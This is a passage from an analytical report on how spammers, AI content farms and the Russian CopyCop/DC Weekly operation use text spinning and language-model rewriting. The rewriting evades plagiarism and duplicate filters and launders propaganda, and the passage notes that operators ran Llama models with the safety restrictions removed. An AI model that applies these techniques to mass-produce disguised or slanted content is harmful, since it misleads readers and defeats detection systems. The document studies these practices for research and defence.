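The "other" pages include near-identical copies, which the researchers did not count as spun, and probably many spun pages that DSpin missed. DSpin could recognise a spun page only if the sample contained another version of it, and the researchers collected pages only once a day. They chose these wikis because spammers were using them, so the figures can't be generalised to the whole web. On GoArticles, a large article directory that tried to keep spam out, DSpin identified 71,876 spun pages, about 7% of the total.

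The pages spammers posted on the wikis were clearly meant to raise search rankings. On average, 99.97% of the pages spun from one source contained links. One campaign spread 716 pages over 228 web domains. On German and Japanese wikis, spammers posted spun English articles, which few visitors would read, with links to a site about cameras. The spun text had to get past duplicate detection, but it hardly needed to be true or readable. Nearly a third of the pages were exact copies, so many spammers didn't spin their text at all.

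### Chatbot rewrites of mainstream news

Ten years later, chatbots could rewrite a news story well enough for people to read. In *Plagiarism-Bot?*, Brewster, Wang and Palmer (2023) identified 37 websites that appeared to use chatbots to rewrite articles from outlets such as CNN, Reuters and The New York Times without giving credit. The three worked for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They found the websites through chatbot messages published by accident, such as an apology for being unable to rewrite a headline.

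Some of these messages show what the operator wanted. One, at the end of a rewritten New York Times story about an American football player, said the chatbot had tried to make the article "Google-friendly". Another introduced its text as a paraphrase meant "to avoid plagiarism". The operator may have wanted to avoid copyright complaints, duplicate filters or both. Rewording may not settle the copyright question. Brewster and colleagues expected courts to decide whether such articles count as original, and a New York Times spokesperson called the football story an unauthorised use of the paper's content.

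Money was another motive. Fifteen of the 37 sites carried automatically placed advertisements for major brands from 55 companies. Many sites seemed to find, rewrite and publish articles without anyone checking the results, so each extra article cost very little.

Brewster and colleagues ran 43 of the rewritten articles through Grammarly's plagiarism checker, which failed to identify the original for 34 of them (79%). It found no plagiarism at all in ten of those 34. The researchers did not run the original articles through the checker, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to rewriting, but the result fits the laboratory tests in which spinning defeated plagiarism checkers. Grammarly replied that its tool detects text copied word for word and can't identify AI-generated text.

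The sample includes only operators careless enough to publish text containing the phrase "As an AI language model". Anyone who removed it first would have escaped notice, so 37 was a minimum and the true number could have been far higher.

### Thousands of AI content farms

NewsGuard now looks for such sites with a machine-text detector from Pangram Labs, and NewsGuard analysts check the results. According to NewsGuard (2026), it had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues list sites in 16 languages. They include a site only if there is evidence that it publishes AI content without much human oversight, doesn't clearly disclose this, and looks like the work of human journalists.

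Some of these 3,006 sites invent stories rather than rewrite other people's news. One, called "News 24", falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship, though the company was not a sponsor. The method could also miss rewriting sites in particular, since detectors in Perrone and Romano's benchmark caught only a minority of human articles that a model had reworded. The benchmark did not test Pangram's detector.

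The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has a much higher count. By July 2025 he had counted more than 4,000 sites, mostly in French (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*), and a year later he had over 15,000 (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*). Part of the increase may come from more searching, and his criteria evidently differ from NewsGuard's.

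Manach says that some sites translate articles from outlets such as Politico, while others paraphrase journalists' work to avoid accusations of "duplicate content". Spinning on the wikis had the same purpose. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, often in large groups that link to one another. They earn money by selling links or from advertising shown to readers who find their articles through Google Discover, a feed of recommended stories.

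In September 2026, Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Brown Brothers Media, which bought news sites and filled them with AI content, had stopped publishing after their investigation, at least temporarily. Buying an established site gives a company a name and readers that a new content farm lacks, and so a way to gain credibility that does not depend on how the articles are worded.

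### DC Weekly

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. It published more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. Nearly everything else on the site came from other outlets and was there to make it look like a real newspaper.

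Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories word for word, mainly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the source. From then on, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Searches for passages from the rewritten articles found no matches, but the researchers could often identify the source because both versions had the same facts, people, quotations and images and appeared on the same day.

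Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had fallen in the two months before the change and including them would have exaggerated the effect. The increase is odd, since copying is even less work than rewriting. One explanation is that the model let the operators use more sources. They could translate Russian state media and take stories from Fox News, then add the slant they wanted. They also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

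One leaked note said that the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light", and another described a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government.

The range of topics widened too. Wack and colleagues calculated the articles' average topic entropy, which is higher when each article is spread more evenly over several topics. It rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they call "almost twice" as high, though it is about one and a half times. The site changed its sources at the same time as its method, so the new mix of topics may reflect what Fox News covers as much as what the model did.

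To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers rated the site equally credible in both periods. Rewriting gave the operators more articles and control over their slant without clearly changing how persuasive each article was.

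*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* suggests that campaigns might also persuade people by using a paraphraser to repeat a claim in different words from many accounts. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly, and campaigns already exploit this by posting identical messages from many accounts. DC Weekly's rewritten articles, by contrast, were mostly filler around a few planted stories.

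### CopyCop

DC Weekly was part of a network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes twelve connected websites with names such as "The Boston Times" and "London Crier". The sites other than DC Weekly had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. New articles appeared every 60 minutes, which suggests automatic publishing. The company names John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, as DC Weekly's operator. Dougan has acknowledged owning the newer sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

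The investigators linked the sites through security certificates, hosting and a shared visitor-tracking service. They used image filenames in Russian letters to find source articles on the news site Gazeta. None of this depended on the articles' wording, but the wording did reveal their purpose. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to the model to write with a conservative slant against the French government.

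Only weeks later, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reported more than 120 new websites, 120 of which the operators had registered in three days. The new AI-generated articles had been shared little or not at all on social media by early June. A false story about Zelensky buying a former home of King Charles, which the network appears to have written by hand, drew much more attention. One post about it had more than 250,000 views in a day.

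Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted about 300 new CopyCop sites in 2025 as of September. The company treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as two names for the same network, so NewsGuard's March 2026 total of 358 Storm-1516 sites is roughly consistent with that count. Those 358 sites make up about 12% of NewsGuard's 3,006 content farms.

Recorded Future examined 35 of CopyCop's new American sites and found that only six had carried the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news, apparently to build credibility until the operators needed them.

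The operators had also begun running their own models, probably versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the safety restrictions removed. Dougan had complained publicly that Western models were biased against Russia's point of view. Recorded Future thinks the switch made mistakes more likely, because removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions. One site published a model's request for clarification.

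CopyCop used rewriting differently from the best-known laboratory test, in which Wu and colleagues had a model disguise fake articles as CNN stories. CopyCop mostly rewrote existing news, some of it accurate and some from Russian state media, and produced its most damaging false stories separately. A fake-news classifier that judged each article on its own could correctly pass much of the rewritten news, which would still make the site look trustworthy when a false story appeared.

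### What Google prohibits

In January 2024 the technology site 404 Media reported that Google News was showing AI-generated articles. One appeared to be a rewrite of a story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, and Google News listed it alongside the original. Google replied that its ranking focuses on the quality of content, which it has long said matters more to it than how a text was produced.

Two months later, Google added "scaled content abuse" to its spam policies. The rule prohibits producing many pages of little value to readers mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether a person or a program writes them. Its examples include taking text from other sites and disguising it with automatic translation or synonym swaps, so it covers both classic spinners and language models. A site that rewrites thousands of news stories and adds nothing would break the rule even if every story were true.

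There is less evidence about enforcement. Google said its changes that spring had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, but this figure covers far more than rewritten news, and outsiders can't check it. Manach's count suggests that rewriting for Google Discover was still worthwhile in 2026, though it doesn't show how many sites Google had removed or ranked lower.

Google also restricts advertising on plagiarised pages, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT-like chatbots create fake news websites, spread misinformation*. Brewster and colleagues still saw advertisements on copycat sites, so such rules did not cut off the sites' advertising income, whoever placed the ads. Several publishers pulled back after pressure from journalists. Two of the sites that NewsGuard contacted deleted the articles in question, and Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing after Futurism's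 investigation.

### Fake-news classifiers in practice

None of these investigations describes anyone rewriting text to beat a fake-news classifier. In the leaked instructions, operators ask for search-friendly wording, political slant or text that won't count as plagiarism. This is only weak evidence that nobody tries to beat classifiers, because investigators saw the instructions of operators who made mistakes, and someone who tested drafts against a classifier before publishing might leave no trace.

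CopyCop's steps to avoid being blocked involved web addresses. Its operators put copies of their French sites at additional addresses, almost certainly so that the content would survive if one was taken down, according to Recorded Future. A related Russian organisation had its articles republished on other websites. This helps where social networks limit the visibility of links to the organisation's own site, and it doesn't require rewriting the articles.

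The investigations also don't show how far platforms rely on text-only fake-news classifiers, and they contain no case of a platform removing or demoting an article because such a classifier flagged it. The automated text checks they describe are plagiarism checkers and Pangram's machine-text detector, neither of which checks whether a story is true. Nobody can say how much a drop in laboratory accuracy would affect readers without knowing which platforms use a fake-news classifier and whether its label alone can block an article.
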